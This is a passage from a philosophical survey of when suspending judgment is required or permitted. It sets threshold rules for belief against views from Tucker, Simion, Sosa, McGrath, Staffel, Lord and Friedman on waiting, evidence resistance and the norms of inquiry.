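Skipper thinks such an explanation is surprisingly hard to find. His Mr. Hazard has no reason to think the number of stars is odd rather than even, but picks an answer anyway on the principle of "nothing ventured, nothing gained". Suppose that true belief is better than suspension, that suspension is better than false belief, and that nobody should choose a dominated option. These assumptions don't rule out Mr. Hazard's belief, because it does better than suspension if he is right. Skipper considers several stronger assumptions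 that might rule it out, and finds each implausible or unmotivated. He concludes that decision theorists must either accept such an assumption or concede that belief gambles can be rational. But the verdict on the coin is more secure than any theory of the value of true belief, so it is reasonable to use that verdict to fix the values.

James was most interested in cases where the evidence favors no answer. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* represents his view with the Hurwicz criterion, a decision rule that ignores probabilities and weighs an option's best possible result against its worst. If being right is worth R, being wrong loses W, and the best result gets weight λ, then believing p scores λR − (1 − λ)W. This is above 0, the score for suspending, when λ is greater than W/(R + W). With R = 1 and W = 9, the threshold is 0.9, so someone whose λ is 0.95 would do better to believe or disbelieve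 p than to suspend, and could choose either. Going beyond the evidence can therefore be rational by this standard. But λ measures how much a person focuses on the best outcome, not how likely that outcome is, so an evidentialist has no reason to let it decide what she believes.

The threshold may also shift with the question. In one of Dorst's examples, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. With a threshold of 2/3, we should believe neither that he will win nor that he will lose. But if someone asks "Who do you think will win?", it is natural to answer "Steve". Dorst suggests that the question makes a wrong answer about who will win less bad. If W falls from 2 to 0.923 while R stays at 1, the threshold drops to just under 0.48 and we believe that Steve will win. To keep us from also believing that he will lose, Dorst requires the value of a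 true belief in p to be less than the penalty for a false belief in its negation. Whenever the threshold for one falls below a half, the threshold for the other is then far enough above a half that we never believe both. So the same evidence can call for suspension before the question and belief after it, but not for both at the same time.

### Whether suspension is the default

At a probability of 0.6, the cautious juror should neither believe nor disbelieve that the defendant is guilty. But a concern for accuracy need not require her to suspend judgment in any richer sense, such as Friedman's or Raleigh's. Dorst deliberately gives suspension and mere non-belief the same score. He argues that neither is more accurate if a proposition is true than if it is false, so if their scores differed, the lower-scoring one would never be worth choosing.

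Tucker, in *Withhold by Default*, defends a requirement to withhold judgment, where withholding is an attitude of neutrality rather than the absence of belief. He starts with cases of tied evidence. If two equally reliable informants contradict each other about p, and you have no other evidence, you must withhold judgment about p. Ties between reasons for action seem to work differently. If pressing either of two buttons would save a life, you may press either one.

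Tucker thinks that reasons for belief combine in the same way as reasons for action, though some philosophers infer that they combine differently. But he also thinks there is always a reason to withhold judgment, whatever the evidence, because only withholding is guaranteed to avoid error. He calls this a reason of respect for the truth. He thinks such respect limits how we may pursue true beliefs, just as we can have reason to respect a person's wish not to be resuscitated even if resuscitation would give them another good year.

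The obvious difficulty is the weight of this default reason. If each informant's testimony has a weight of 100 and the default reason has a weight of 1, the testimony for p seems to outweigh the default reason, leaving nothing to forbid believing p. A default reason heavy enough to win every tie would be implausibly strong. Tucker replies that equal reasons for belief and disbelief cancel out, so any default reason, however small, is enough. He compares this to a case in which a dictator will spare the same ten people whatever you do, but will torture someone for two hours if you do nothing, for one hour if you press the left button, and not at all if you press the right one. The ten lives matter far more than the torture, but they make no difference to what you should do.

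This works only if a piece of evidence can have one weight when belief competes with disbelief and another when belief competes with withholding, which Tucker accepts. He also allows the default reason to be heavier than the minimum. If its weight is 10, belief is permissible only when the evidence favors p by at least 10. The default reason then has much the same role as W in the threshold rule, and Tucker says the more averse to error epistemic rationality is, the weightier this reason is.

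Tucker's account gives withholding priority over belief and disbelief, which a tie seems to require. It is less clear that the account gives withholding priority over having no attitude at all, since someone who drops the question also avoids error. Tucker assumes that a person who has considered a proposition must believe it, disbelieve it or withhold, and an opponent who thinks she could instead have no attitude will want an argument for that assumption.

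### Balanced evidence and insufficient evidence

Evidence can be too weak for belief without being evenly balanced, as when the juror's evidence supports a probability of 0.6. Simion (2024), in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension*, distinguishes two responses that can be called "suspension". Suspending full belief is permissible when there is too little support for a justified belief, and a person who does so may still think p more likely than not. Full neutrality, which takes no side, is justified only when the evidence for and against p is equally weighty.

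In one of Simion's examples, a sexist named George suspends judgment about where Glasgow Central station is, even though Anna has told him that it is to the right. Whether or not he has enough evidence for full belief, he should at least be more confident that the station is to the right than that it isn't, so he would be wrong to be neutral even if he were right to suspend belief.

This removes one apparent conflict, because the juror can satisfy both a requirement to be 60 percent confident that the defendant is guilty and a requirement to suspend full belief about it. The requirements would conflict only if she had to be neutral in the stronger sense, and uneven evidence gives her no reason to be.

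Simion adds that the reason for suspending matters. Someone might have too little evidence for belief but suspend judgment out of wishful thinking. Her evidence would justify suspension, but she wouldn't be suspending justifiably. On Simion's view, suspending justifiably requires forming the attitude through a properly functioning capacity for generating knowledge.

### Suspending for lack of competence

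Ernest Sosa also judges suspension by the thinker's abilities. In *Suspension as Spandrel* (2019), he bases his account on a general theory of attempts, which he develops further in *Epistemic Explanations* (2021). An attempt is apt if it succeeds because of the agent's competence. Sosa's example is a huntress, Diana, who can go wrong by taking too risky a shot or by passing up one that she would have made through skill. A thinker who asks whether p is true likewise aims to judge if and only if her judgment would be apt. She suspends properly when her suspension rests sufficiently on her lack of the competence needed to answer aptly.

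This applies only to someone who has taken up the question. A tennis player who feels a heart attack coming on should stop playing, but Sosa says this is a decision about her life, not about tennis. He likewise treats the decision whether to inquire into something at all as a matter of intellectual ethics, outside the theory of knowledge.

In *On the accuracy and aptness of suspension*, Bernecker and Rosa (2025) argue that Sosa's account makes accurate and apt suspension both too easy and too hard. They draw on standard problem cases in epistemology, including clairvoyance and the brain in a vat, and it is easy to see how these could support both objections. A brain in a vat with experiences just like ours would be wrong about its surroundings, so its judgments about them couldn't be apt. If suspending is accurate whenever judging wouldn't be apt, the brain could suspend accurately on a whim,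 which seems too easy. A reliable clairvoyant with no reason to trust her power presents the opposite problem. It seems sensible for her to suspend judgment about what she "sees", but if her power counts as a competence, she has the competence to answer. Sosa can reply to the second problem, since he also requires a good judge to assess her own risk of error, and the clairvoyant can't do that. The first is harder for him, because the brain's failure doesn't depend on how things seem to it.

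### Evidence a person should have had

Evidentialism seems too lenient on people who have little evidence because they didn't listen. *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance* (Simion, 2024) describes a scientist, Gabriel, who runs two experiments. The first strongly supports his hypothesis and the second strongly supports its negation, so he suspends judgment. His colleague Dana then finds a serious flaw in the second experiment and tells him. Gabriel never believes what women tell him, so he continues to suspend judgment. In a second version, he stops paying attention whenever a woman speaks to him, so he doesn't register what Dana says.

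Simion thinks that Gabriel's suspension is unjustified in both versions. Sosa's account has trouble with this, since Gabriel's prejudice does deprive him of the competence to learn from Dana, and he suspends because of it. Sosa could call Gabriel negligent for ignoring a more reliable way of checking his view, like someone who adds a long column of figures in her head with a calculator beside her. But if a flatmate in the kitchen tells you that there is milk, you aren't negligent for believing him, even though you could have looked yourself. Simion concludes that negligence depends on what a person *should* have checked, and that Sosa's theory doesn't explain that "should". Sosa has since replied that more reliable means matter only if the original performance was lacking, which explains why believing the flatmate isn't negligent. Simion answers that a generally excellent scientist might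 once fail to give a colleague's testimony its due weight. Even competent people sometimes fail, so the lapse needn't count against his competence, but his suspension would still be unjustified.

Miracchi (2019), in *When Evidence Isn't Enough*, extends Sosa's argument that evidentialism can't adequately explain how we assess suspension. She applies it even to the kind of evidentialism Timothy Williamson defends, on which a person's evidence is what she knows. On Miracchi's view, suspension is permissible when it manifests respect for the aim of knowing. This would explain Gabriel's failure even in the second version, because someone who ignores evidence he could easily have had shows little respect for what it takes to know.

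Simion doubts that suspending judgment is proper exactly when it manifests respect for knowledge. A conspiracy theorist with little respect for knowledge might still properly suspend judgment about whether there is milk in the fridge if two people tell him different things. A careful thinker might manifest respect for knowledge but still misjudge her evidence and suspend when she should believe.

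An evidentialist needn't accept the verdict on Gabriel. McCain (2023), in *Evidentialism, Judgment, and Suspension*, answers three challenges from Sosa on the evidentialist's behalf. Evidentialists can also use Feldman and Conee's reply about the vain physicist who misses his colleague's objection. Gabriel is a bad listener, but if he heard nothing, suspension still fits the evidence he has. In the first version, however, he heard Dana and so had her testimony, and evidentialists can agree with Simion that he was wrong to ignore it.

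The second version doesn't show that Gabriel faces a conflict either. If Feldman and Conee are right, he should suspend judgment, and if Simion is right, he shouldn't. He would face a conflict only if a single true theory imposed both requirements.

### Whether strong evidence requires belief

Clifford's principle forbids believing without enough evidence, but it doesn't require belief when there is enough, so someone who suspended judgment about everything would comply with it. Simion thinks epistemologists have worried too much about believing on weak evidence and too little about refusing to believe on strong evidence.

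She argues mainly against the view that belief is permissible if and only if it is knowledge, so that people should suspend judgment about whatever they don't know. Suppose a man falsely believes that there is no climate change. Experts tell him that there is, but because of political bias he won't believe them, and he suspends judgment. Knowing something involves believing it, so he doesn't know that the climate is changing. The view implies that he ought to suspend judgment, even though his refusal to believe is the reason he doesn't know. This reasoning would oblige anyone who suspends judgment about anything to do so, which can't be right.

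Simion's alternative is that our cognitive capacities have the function of generating knowledge. On this view, a capacity that works properly produces belief when there is enough evidence and suspension when there isn't. *Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction* (Simion 2024) treats a failure to respond to evidence as a failure of this function. If that is right, a person who has sufficient evidence for a belief ought to hold it, and is not merely permitted to.

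The climate case makes it hard to deny that suspending against strong evidence can be an epistemic failure. Whether it always is one is less clear, because the man is biased as well as unconvinced. The scientist who has a single lapse supports Simion better, since he isn't prejudiced, but he too misjudges what he was told. Someone else might weigh the same evidence correctly, think p 95 percent likely, and suspend only because she wants to be surer before she commits herself. Under the threshold rule, she should believe p if she sets W at 9, but not if she sets it at 99. Calling her caution a malfunction requires some independent reason to think 99 is too high.

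Many philosophers deny that high probability is ever enough for belief. They say that if you hold one of 1,001 lottery tickets, you should believe only that you will probably lose. Dorst disagrees, pointing out that people readily say of such a ticket "I think it will lose", and that it sounds odd to say that something is probable but that you don't think so. If Dorst's opponents are right, W/(R + W) gives only the minimum probability for belief, and something else has to turn the permission into a requirement.

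### The consequences nobody considers

A general duty to believe what one's evidence supports would seem to require far too much, because everything a person knows has countless trivial consequences. If she knows that it is Tuesday, her evidence conclusively supports the claim that it is Tuesday or the moon is made of cheese, and she could keep adding alternatives forever. As Tucker explains, Stewart Cohen uses cases like this to argue that the strength of a person's reasons doesn't settle what she is required to believe. She has overwhelming reason to believe such a consequence and none to disbelieve it, but she isn't required to believe it if she has never thought of it.

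Tucker responds that these propositions aren't yet up for evaluation. If someone offers you a billion dollars to jump into a swimming pool right now and the nearest pool is three miles away, you aren't required to jump, because you can't. Likewise, you can't take an attitude toward a proposition until you have considered it. On this view, a person has a duty to believe p if she has considered it and her evidence for it is strong enough.

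Simion limits the duty differently, tying what a person ought to believe to what she is in a position to know. That depends on what someone with her capacities can easily take in, and nobody can take in everything in view. While you are absorbed in counting the windows of a skyscraper, you aren't in a position to know that a man in a green hat is leaving the station behind you, so you have no duty to believe it.

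Both answers dispose of the trivial consequences, but they differ about Gabriel. When he doesn't listen to Dana, he never considers whether his second experiment was flawed. On Tucker's view, that question seems to be outside the range of evaluation, so Gabriel isn't required to believe anything about it. Simion can say that Gabriel could easily have taken in what Dana told him, so he ought to have believed it. Her duty to believe is stronger, but it depends on what counts as "easy", which is bound to be vague. The conditional duty is enough for most apparent conflicts between belief and suspension, because they involve someone already thinking about the question.

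### Evidence that permits both

Even a person who has considered the question and assessed her evidence well may have some latitude, as Jackson thinks the juror in her murder trial example does. In another of Jackson's examples, an investor is considering a startup with rapid growth, a strong team and several experienced backers. But the market is crowded, some of the growth figures may be inflated, and trusted advisors disagree. Jackson thinks the investor may believe that the company will succeed, disbelieve it or withhold judgment. If the company then signs a major contract and its early revenue beats expectations, disbelief is no longer permissible, but she may still believe or withhold judgment because the remaining doubts are real and hard to weigh against the good news.

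Jackson argues that evidence of such different kinds often doesn't combine into a single verdict. She also appeals to inference to the best explanation, in which we believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, because several explanations can be equally good. She contrasts her view with narrower arguments for epistemic options, such as Blake Roeber's. In his example, you walk toward a road sign. At first you can't read it and should withhold judgment, and by the end you can plainly see that it says "Exit 31". Roeber argues that somewhere in between, your evidence supports believing and withholding equally well. Such moments pass quickly, whereas Jackson thinks epistemic options are common.

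James's two aims provide another way for both belief and suspension to be permissible. Suppose that the evidence makes p 80 percent likely and that both W = 2 and W = 9 are reasonable when R = 1. If W = 2, the threshold for belief is about 0.67 and the person should believe p, but if W = 9, the threshold is 0.9 and she should suspend judgment. Jackson reports that Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) argue that a person may sometimes choose her attitude to risk together with her belief, so she may either take the risk and believe or be cautious and suspend. As Jackson points out, this can't make belief and disbelief both permissible, and it is unclear how often people may change their attitude to risk.

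The threshold rule doesn't refute these arguments, because it assumes a single probability and a single pair of values. In Jackson's cases, it is doubtful that the evidence fixes a probability, and James's challenge is to show that everyone must have the same values. But the arguments are weaker near the extremes. If the startup's fraud has been proved in court and its accounts are empty, the investor seems to have no latitude left. People can have latitude when the evidence is mixed and still be required to believe when it is overwhelming.

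Tucker's theory helps clarify the dispute. He usually assumes that a reason requires a response to the same degree that it justifies it. He notes that this could be false, as it seems to be in ethics, where a person may spend money on a night out even though giving it to charity would be better. If evidence can justify belief without requiring it, someone with good evidence may either believe or withhold belief.

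### Why a conflict needs a requirement to believe

A permission can't conflict with a requirement, as Simion also points out. So if the cautious juror's evidence makes it 95 percent likely that the defendant is guilty but only permits her to believe it, she can obey a requirement from another source to suspend judgment without violating any other requirement. She faces a conflict only if she is also required to believe that the defendant is guilty.

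A ban on both suspending and disbelieving would amount to such a requirement only if she couldn't drop the question altogether.

The requirement to believe follows from the threshold rule, provided that a person ought to take the option with the highest expected value. The competing requirement to suspend must come from something other than how probable her present evidence makes the answer, because the threshold rule requires suspension only when that probability is too low for belief.

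## Waiting for better evidence or a clearer head

A person can have strong evidence for an answer and still seem to have good reason to wait before accepting it. McGrath gives two examples in *Being Neutral*. In the first, which he takes from Mark Schroeder, a patient has spots on her skin that could be cancerous. She has had suspicious spots several times before, and every test came back negative, so she has good but not conclusive reason to think the new ones are benign. Her doctor follows standard practice and orders a test, which will give a definitive result in a few days. In the second, a variant of an example in Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), someone is trying to work out at midnight which of two insurance plans is the better deal. She is tired, she knows she will think more clearly in the morning, and she doesn't need an answer until tomorrow evening.

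It seems reasonable for both of them to suspend judgment, but their reasons for doing so are not evidence about the questions they are asking. The fact that a test result is coming, unlike the result itself, doesn't bear on whether the spots are benign, though it would if the doctor had ordered the test because these spots looked worse than the earlier ones. McGrath notes some special exceptions. For example, if I am wondering whether I will live past today, knowing that I will get decisive evidence tomorrow is itself evidence that I will live that long.

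Suppose that the patient's evidence makes it 95 percent likely that the spots are benign, and that her threshold for belief is 90 percent. There then seems to be a clash:

1. Her evidence is strong enough for belief, so she ought to believe that the spots are benign.
2. A definitive result is on its way, so she ought to suspend judgment until it arrives.
3. She can't do both, at least not rationally.

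Schroeder reads the example slightly differently, taking the pending test to be a reason *against believing*. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* (Schroeder 2012), he uses such reasons to attack a popular theory of why a bribe for believing something is what philosophers call the "wrong kind" of reason to believe it. According to the theory, the bribe is the wrong kind of reason because it concerns the state of believing rather than the thing believed. But the pending test also concerns the state of believing, since it doesn't change the chance of cancer, and it doesn't seem to be the wrong kind of reason. If Schroeder is right, a fact that isn't evidence can count directly against a belief that the evidence supports.

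### Traditionalism and two ways of being neutral

The two examples threaten a view McGrath calls "traditionalism." On this view, belief, disbelief and a neutral attitude are the only options, each excludes the others, and each can be justified. Their justification depends only on the strength of a person's present epistemic position on the question, including how strongly her evidence supports an answer and whether she appreciates how strongly it does. It doesn't depend on whether she will have better evidence later or be better at assessing it, how much she values knowing the answer, or how likely she is to find it. Evidentialism is one version, but someone who explains justification by the reliability of a person's thinking could also be a traditionalist.

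His defence relies on the distinction between putting off judgment and having intermediate confidence. The pending test gives the patient a reason to put off judgment, but not to be less confident. It would be odd for her to drop from 95 percent to 60 on hearing that a routine test had been ordered. Likewise, the prospect of a clearer head tomorrow is no reason to be unsure tonight about which plan is better. (Tiredness might be a reason if it suggests that she has already reasoned badly, but then what matters is her present condition, not the comparison with tomorrow.) Traditionalism is a view about doxastic attitudes, and putting off judgment isn't one, so the examples don't refute it.

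The case of the document about the prisoner's torture is the reverse. Its reader has a reason not to put off judgment, because an official is about to destroy the document, but she should still be unsure, because it leaves the question evenly balanced. If she picked an answer because this was her last chance, she would believe it on evidence that didn't favor it over the alternative. Future events can affect when she should try to answer, but they can't improve the evidence she has now.

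### Whether the clash remains

This seems right, but it doesn't remove the clash, since someone who puts off a belief still lacks it. If the patient's evidence requires her to believe that the spots are benign, she fails to meet that requirement by waiting, whatever we call her reason.

One response is that the pending test does not require her to wait. If she weighs truth and error as the cautious juror does, believing at 95 percent has an expected value of 0.5, while suspending has a value of 0. The definitive result will arrive in a few days whatever she does now, and she can then form a true belief worth 1. By this reckoning, she does better to believe now and revise later if necessary than to have no belief in the meantime.

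The calculation changes if believing now would get in the way of a better belief later. The insurance case is closer to this, since the tired person will rethink the plans only if she leaves the question open. The value of waiting also depends on what counts as success. McGrath (2021), in *Epistemic Norms for Waiting (and Suspension)*, understands belief as having one's mind made up, and holds that an inquirer aims at a belief that amounts to knowledge. If the patient's evidence isn't enough for knowledge, a belief formed now would fail by that standard even if it were true.

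Another response is to deny that her evidence requires belief. In *Being Neutral*, McGrath uses "justified" to mean permitted, and he thinks we can fill in the patient's case so that she may believe but needn't. For example, her evidence might be barely good enough to justify belief, and she might not fully appreciate its force. She could then wait without violating any requirement. This response works for borderline cases, but it is less convincing when the evidence is far above the threshold for justified belief.

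In the later paper, McGrath finds it plausible that if you epistemically ought to form a belief, it is not true that you epistemically ought to wait. But he also thinks that whether to wait depends on how well waiting serves your aim of believing when, and only when, you would know. These two ideas conflict. Suppose you have enough evidence for an answer, but an oracle with a long and perfect record will soon tell you whether it is correct. If you care much more about not believing without knowledge than about missing out on knowledge, it seems that you ought to wait, although your evidence is above the threshold for belief. Raising the threshold to absolutely conclusive evidence wouldn't remove the conflict, because you might have such evidence without being in a position to know that you have it, and the oracle would still improve your chances of achieving your aim.

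Perhaps knowing about the oracle raises the amount of evidence you need, so that you no longer ought to believe. McGrath doesn't rule this out, but he prefers to change the form of the requirement to believe. On his "two-stage" norm, you ought to form a belief in p at a given time if and only if

1. you ought to go ahead with forming a belief about whether p at that time, and
2. you ought, conditional on going ahead, to form the belief that p.

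"Going ahead" includes both trying to make up your mind and letting it happen. Evidence determines what you should believe if you go ahead, and the value of waiting helps determine whether you should go ahead. He compares this to choosing an insurance plan after reading only half the information packet. Plan A may be the one to pick if you choose now, but it doesn't follow that you ought to pick it now, because you may have good reason to finish reading first.

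Neither the narrow-scope nor the wide-scope reading of "conditional" gives the right result here. On the narrow reading, if the patient went ahead when she ought to have waited, she would acquire a duty to believe that the spots are benign. On the wide reading, she ought to make it true that *if she goes ahead, she believes that they are benign*. But she can do that by not going ahead, so whenever she ought to wait, the requirement holds whatever her evidence is. In those cases, she also ought to make it true that *if she goes ahead, she believes that they are cancerous*.

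McGrath therefore uses a third reading, familiar from the claim that if you are going to kill someone, you ought to do it gently. The comparison is only among situations in which you kill. It doesn't imply that you ought to kill gently, since you ought not to kill at all. Similarly, of the situations in which the patient goes ahead, the best are those in which she believes the spots are benign. If she ought to wait, it doesn't follow that she ought to believe this now.

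The two-stage norm removes the clash, because the patient's evidence no longer requires her to believe anything unless she ought to go ahead. The norm also has some independent support. McGrath discusses an example from Mark Nelson in which you are hailing a taxi and have excellent visual evidence of a bird nearby, but form no belief about it. You have done nothing wrong, but if you had tried to settle whether there was a bird, it seems you ought to have believed there was.

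But the norm is a problem for evidentialists, because it makes what a person unconditionally ought to believe depend partly on how much she cares about the answer and when she needs it. McGrath suggests that those who dislike this could call the two-stage norm "practical-cum-epistemic" and keep "epistemic" for the part that depends only on evidence.

A more serious problem comes from one of McGrath's own examples. A US senator knows the scientific consensus on climate change and regards it as strong evidence. He wants to make up his mind, but he conveniently cares far more about not believing without knowledge than about missing out on knowledge. The proposed norms allow him to wait, and perhaps even require it. McGrath replies that the senator *morally* ought to place more value on having the knowledge. That is probably true, but it gives us no epistemic objection to the senator while he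 waits, and many people will agree with Simion that there is one. The problem would be worse if people may also choose more ambitious aims than knowledge. Willard-Kyle (2022), in *Valuable ignorance*, defends that kind of freedom against a tradition that includes Chisholm, Feldman and Sosa, on which a single standard determines when to close an inquiry.

The norm also applies only to forming a belief. A patient who concluded last week that her spots were benign, and then hears about the test, can't put off forming that belief. To suspend judgment, she would have to give up a belief that her evidence supports. McGrath leaves such cases for later work, although he mentions the idea that people ought to keep a belief if they reconsider it. If that is right, the patient could perhaps decline to reconsider until the result comes, but she would still have her belief in the meantime, so she wouldn't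 be suspending judgment.

### Evidence a person has not finished thinking through

McGrath's defence of traditionalism assumes that when a person is justified in being unsure, it is because her evidence supports being unsure. Staffel's *Suspension in Inquiry* (2024) presents a case in which this seems false. Detective Fletcher is investigating a murder and expects a DNA result tomorrow that will probably be decisive. In one version, her present evidence doesn't point to any particular suspect, so it justifies her uncertainty, and the coming result justifies putting off judgment. In the second version, her evidence already points to the gardener. She would realize this if she thought for another couple of hours, but she has decided to wait until tomorrow. Staffel asks us to assume that she isn't being lazy or irresponsible.

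Fletcher still seems justified in being unsure who did it. But her total evidence supports high confidence that it was the gardener, so traditional theories imply that her uncertainty is unjustified. The DNA result can't be what justifies her uncertainty, because she would seem just as reasonable if no further evidence were coming and she hadn't finished thinking.

A traditionalist might say that Fletcher is justified because she doesn't yet appreciate what her evidence supports. Staffel answers with a second detective, Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion from some of his evidence and overlooks another piece that undermines it. He doesn't appreciate his evidence either, but this doesn't justify his belief. On the usual theories, justification depends on whether a person is *capable* of seeing what her evidence supports, and Fletcher is.

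Staffel explains the difference by distinguishing "terminal" attitudes, which conclude a person's reasoning, from "transitional" attitudes, which she has while still reasoning. Terminal attitudes have to fit the total evidence, as traditional theories maintain. A transitional attitude is rational for the time being, or "pro tem", if the person is settling the question in a permissible way and her attitude fits the evidence she has considered so far and how she has considered it. Fletcher is thinking about the relevant evidence in an ordinary way and hasn't yet put it together, so she is right to be unsure for now. Tupper has drawn his conclusion, and it doesn't fit his evidence.

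This means having two standards of justification. A more economical idea is that reasoning produces new evidence. Fletcher's evidence would then support being unsure tonight, and would support suspecting the gardener only once she had seen the connection. Staffel argues that this leads to a regress. Let E be evidence that supports a hypothesis h:

- To be justified in believing h, Fletcher must see that E supports h.
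- If seeing this adds to her evidence, she now has a larger body of evidence, E\*.
- She must then see that E\* supports h, which gives her E\*\*, and so on without end.

The regress stops if such insights don't count as evidence, but then gaining them can't explain why her evidence supports different attitudes at different stages. Staffel concludes that an account of justification can't cover all the cases if it is both traditionalist and parsimonious (having only one standard).

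The argument assumes that Fletcher's uncertainty is justified and not merely excusable. An evidentialist could say that she ought to be confident that the gardener did it, but that nobody can blame her for needing more time. I don't think the example alone settles this, but Staffel's description is more natural. It is hard to see what Fletcher should do differently tonight, since becoming confident of the gardener's guilt before seeing why would hardly be an improvement.

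Unlike the patient, who knows what her evidence supports and wants more of it, Fletcher doesn't know what hers supports. On Staffel's view, Fletcher faces no clash, because her attitude is transitional and only the standard for transitional attitudes applies to it. This view is less satisfying if she has to act before she has finished thinking, for example by deciding tonight whether to let the gardener leave the country. Staffel recognizes that people sometimes have to rely on a transitional attitude when time runs out. It may then matter a great deal that their total evidence supports something else.

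### Reasons to suspend as competitors of evidence

Errol Lord accepts that reasons other than evidence can compete with evidence and sometimes outweigh it. In *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic*, he asks which neutral states compete with belief, and argues that an intention to have no view does not. He imagines a tobacco company scientist in the early 1990s who has seen overwhelming evidence that smoking causes serious disease. The scientist's lawyer tells him he would be safer in court if he could truthfully say he had no opinion. He has decisive reason to *intend* to have no opinion, but the evidence still requires him to believe that smoking causes serious disease.

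Lord thinks that two kinds of suspension do compete with belief. One is a questioning attitude, which disposes a person to look for the answer. The other disposes her to ignore the question, which might be sensible if someone asks whether Karl Marx had an even number of food particles in his beard when he died. A believer is disposed to proceed as if her belief is true. Both kinds of suspension by nature lack that disposition, so reasons for either are reasons against believing.

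Lord illustrates this with a pair of well-known cases. Sarah and Yvette drive past their bank on a Friday and see a long line. Sarah was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she has good reason to think the bank will be open tomorrow. In the first case, it doesn't matter when they deposit their check. In the second, their mortgage payment is due on Sunday, and they can't cover it without the deposit. Their evidence is the same in both cases, but Lord holds that believing the bank will be open is rational only in the first. In the second, the mortgage gives them a strong reason to adopt a questioning attitude, which defeats their evidence.

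The threshold rule could describe the difference by treating a false belief as worse when the mortgage is at stake. Schroeder argues that how bad an error would be can't fully explain the difference, and that the explanation must also include reasons for and against withholding. Either way, Sarah and Yvette don't face conflicting requirements. If Lord is right, their reason to suspend outweighs their evidence, so they ought to suspend, and they violate no requirement by doing so.

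The bank cases don't clearly show that stakes have this effect, though. The mortgage is a reason to check whether the bank will be open, but people often check things they believe. Lord himself mentions a surgeon who rationally believes that she must remove a patient's liver and is still disposed to gather more information. He replies that this disposition isn't enough for a questioning attitude, which also requires not proceeding as if the answer were settled. That is fair, but an evidentialist can then say that Sarah and Yvette should keep their belief and check anyway.

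His other pair of cases is harder to reconcile with the tobacco scientist. Jason, a struggling PhD student, has put nearly all his adult effort into getting where he is and has no good alternative to an academic career. Evidence is mounting that he won't succeed. Shep has the same evidence, but he has little passion for his subject and a trust fund. Lord suggests that Jason may rationally suspend judgment about whether he will succeed and ignore some of the evidence, while Shep perhaps should believe that he will fail. But the scientist would also benefit from ignoring the evidence, and Lord thinks he ought to believe what it shows. We need an explanation of why Jason's career can be a reason to suspend judgment and ignore evidence when the scientist's legal trouble can't.

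Lilly has raised the more radical worry that there may be no reasons to suspend judgment at all. One way to reach this worry starts with an argument McGrath has heard in conversation. If the patient's evidence is good enough for belief, she ought to believe, and so has no reason to suspend. If it isn't, the weakness of her evidence is the real reason to suspend, and the pending test adds nothing. But Friedman points out that weak evidence is only a reason not to believe, so nothing seems to be left that could be a reason to suspend.

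The argument fails at its first step because, as McGrath replies, evidence can be good enough to permit belief without requiring it. And even if the patient ought to believe, she could still have some reason to suspend judgment, though her evidence outweighs it, just as someone who ought to keep a promise can have some reason to break it. McGrath also rejects the second step, because weak evidence is no reason to put off judgment for someone who doesn't care about the answer and has no reason to care.

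Conor McHugh defends a general theory of reasons on which a reason for a response is a premise of good reasoning that leads to that response. In *What is Good Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way hold that good reasoning takes a person from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things being equal. The patient's earlier test results are a reason to believe that her spots are benign because she can reason well from those results to that belief. Some critics object that the theory can't account for reasons to suspend judgment. In *Reasons to Suspend Judgment as Premises of Good Reasoning*, McHugh argues that it can, given some plausible assumptions about suspension, reasoning and reasons for conflicting responses.

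This could apply to the pending test. The patient might think, "The result will settle it on Thursday, so I'll leave the question open until then." If that is good reasoning, the test is a reason to suspend even though it isn't evidence. An evidentialist could still follow McGrath and deny that the test is a reason for a doxastic attitude. McHugh considers a reply of this kind to Schmidt, who argues that the incoherence of a person's beliefs can be a reason to suspend without being evidence about which of them is true.

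The patient can also reason well from her earlier results to the belief that the spots are benign. She then has reasons for two responses that she can't rationally combine, which is a common situation. These reasons would create conflicting requirements only if each were strong enough to require its response despite the other.

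## Suspending judgment in order to inquire

When an evidentialist advises Sarah and Yvette to keep their belief about the bank and check anyway, the advice assumes that people can rationally inquire into something they already believe. Friedman (2019) denies this in *Inquiry and Belief*. If she is right, anyone who ought to look into a question ought not to believe an answer in the meantime, and that requirement could conflict with strong evidence for the answer.

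A year later, Friedman raised a second clash, which concerns questions that a person is *not* looking into. Concentrating on one question means ignoring evidence about others, but the usual norms of belief allow people to form any belief their evidence supports. Both clashes involve norms of inquiry, which Friedman calls "zetetic" norms, from a Greek verb for seeking, but only the first is directly about suspending judgment.

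### Believing an answer while asking the question

In Friedman's main examples, Inspector Morse, a fictional Oxford detective, investigates the murder of a doctor. In the ordinary version, Morse has no idea who did it and wants to find out. In the second, he shot the doctor himself and questions witnesses only to avoid suspicion. In the third, an old enemy has planted false memories in his mind and evidence in his flat, so he wrongly believes he is the killer and questions witnesses for the same reason. Friedman thinks only the first Morse is really inquiring. The other two do what an inquirer would do, but they aren't curious or wondering who killed the doctor.

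Friedman adds a corrupt Morse to rule out the possibility that the guilty man fails to wonder who did it only because he doesn't want the truth to come out. The corrupt Morse badly wants a conviction, but he has learned the killer's name from gangster friends and isn't wondering who did it either.

People can believe an answer and still wonder about the question if the belief slips their mind. Someone who knows where her keys are may wonder for a moment where she left them. It is much harder to imagine a person doing both in full awareness. The same is true of believing both a claim and its negation, which is incoherent whether or not the person notices. Friedman concludes that believing and inquiring are incoherent too, and proposes a norm called "Don't Believe and Inquire" (DBI):

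- **DBI:** One ought not to inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it.

DBI applies only to belief in a complete answer, because a partial answer leaves something to find out. If you believe that the person at the corner table is drinking tea, you can still ask who else in the café is drinking it. DBI is a wide-scope norm, so it doesn't determine whether to give up the belief or the inquiry. Friedman thinks DBI explains why "Morse killed the doctor, but I wonder who killed the doctor" sounds bad.

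A related norm, often called the ignorance norm, forbids inquiring into a question whose answer one knows. Friedman defended it in *Why Suspend Judging?*. It is weaker than DBI, because anyone who knows an answer also believes it, but many people who believe an answer don't know it. If the Morse with planted memories began to wonder who the killer was, he would violate DBI but not the ignorance norm.

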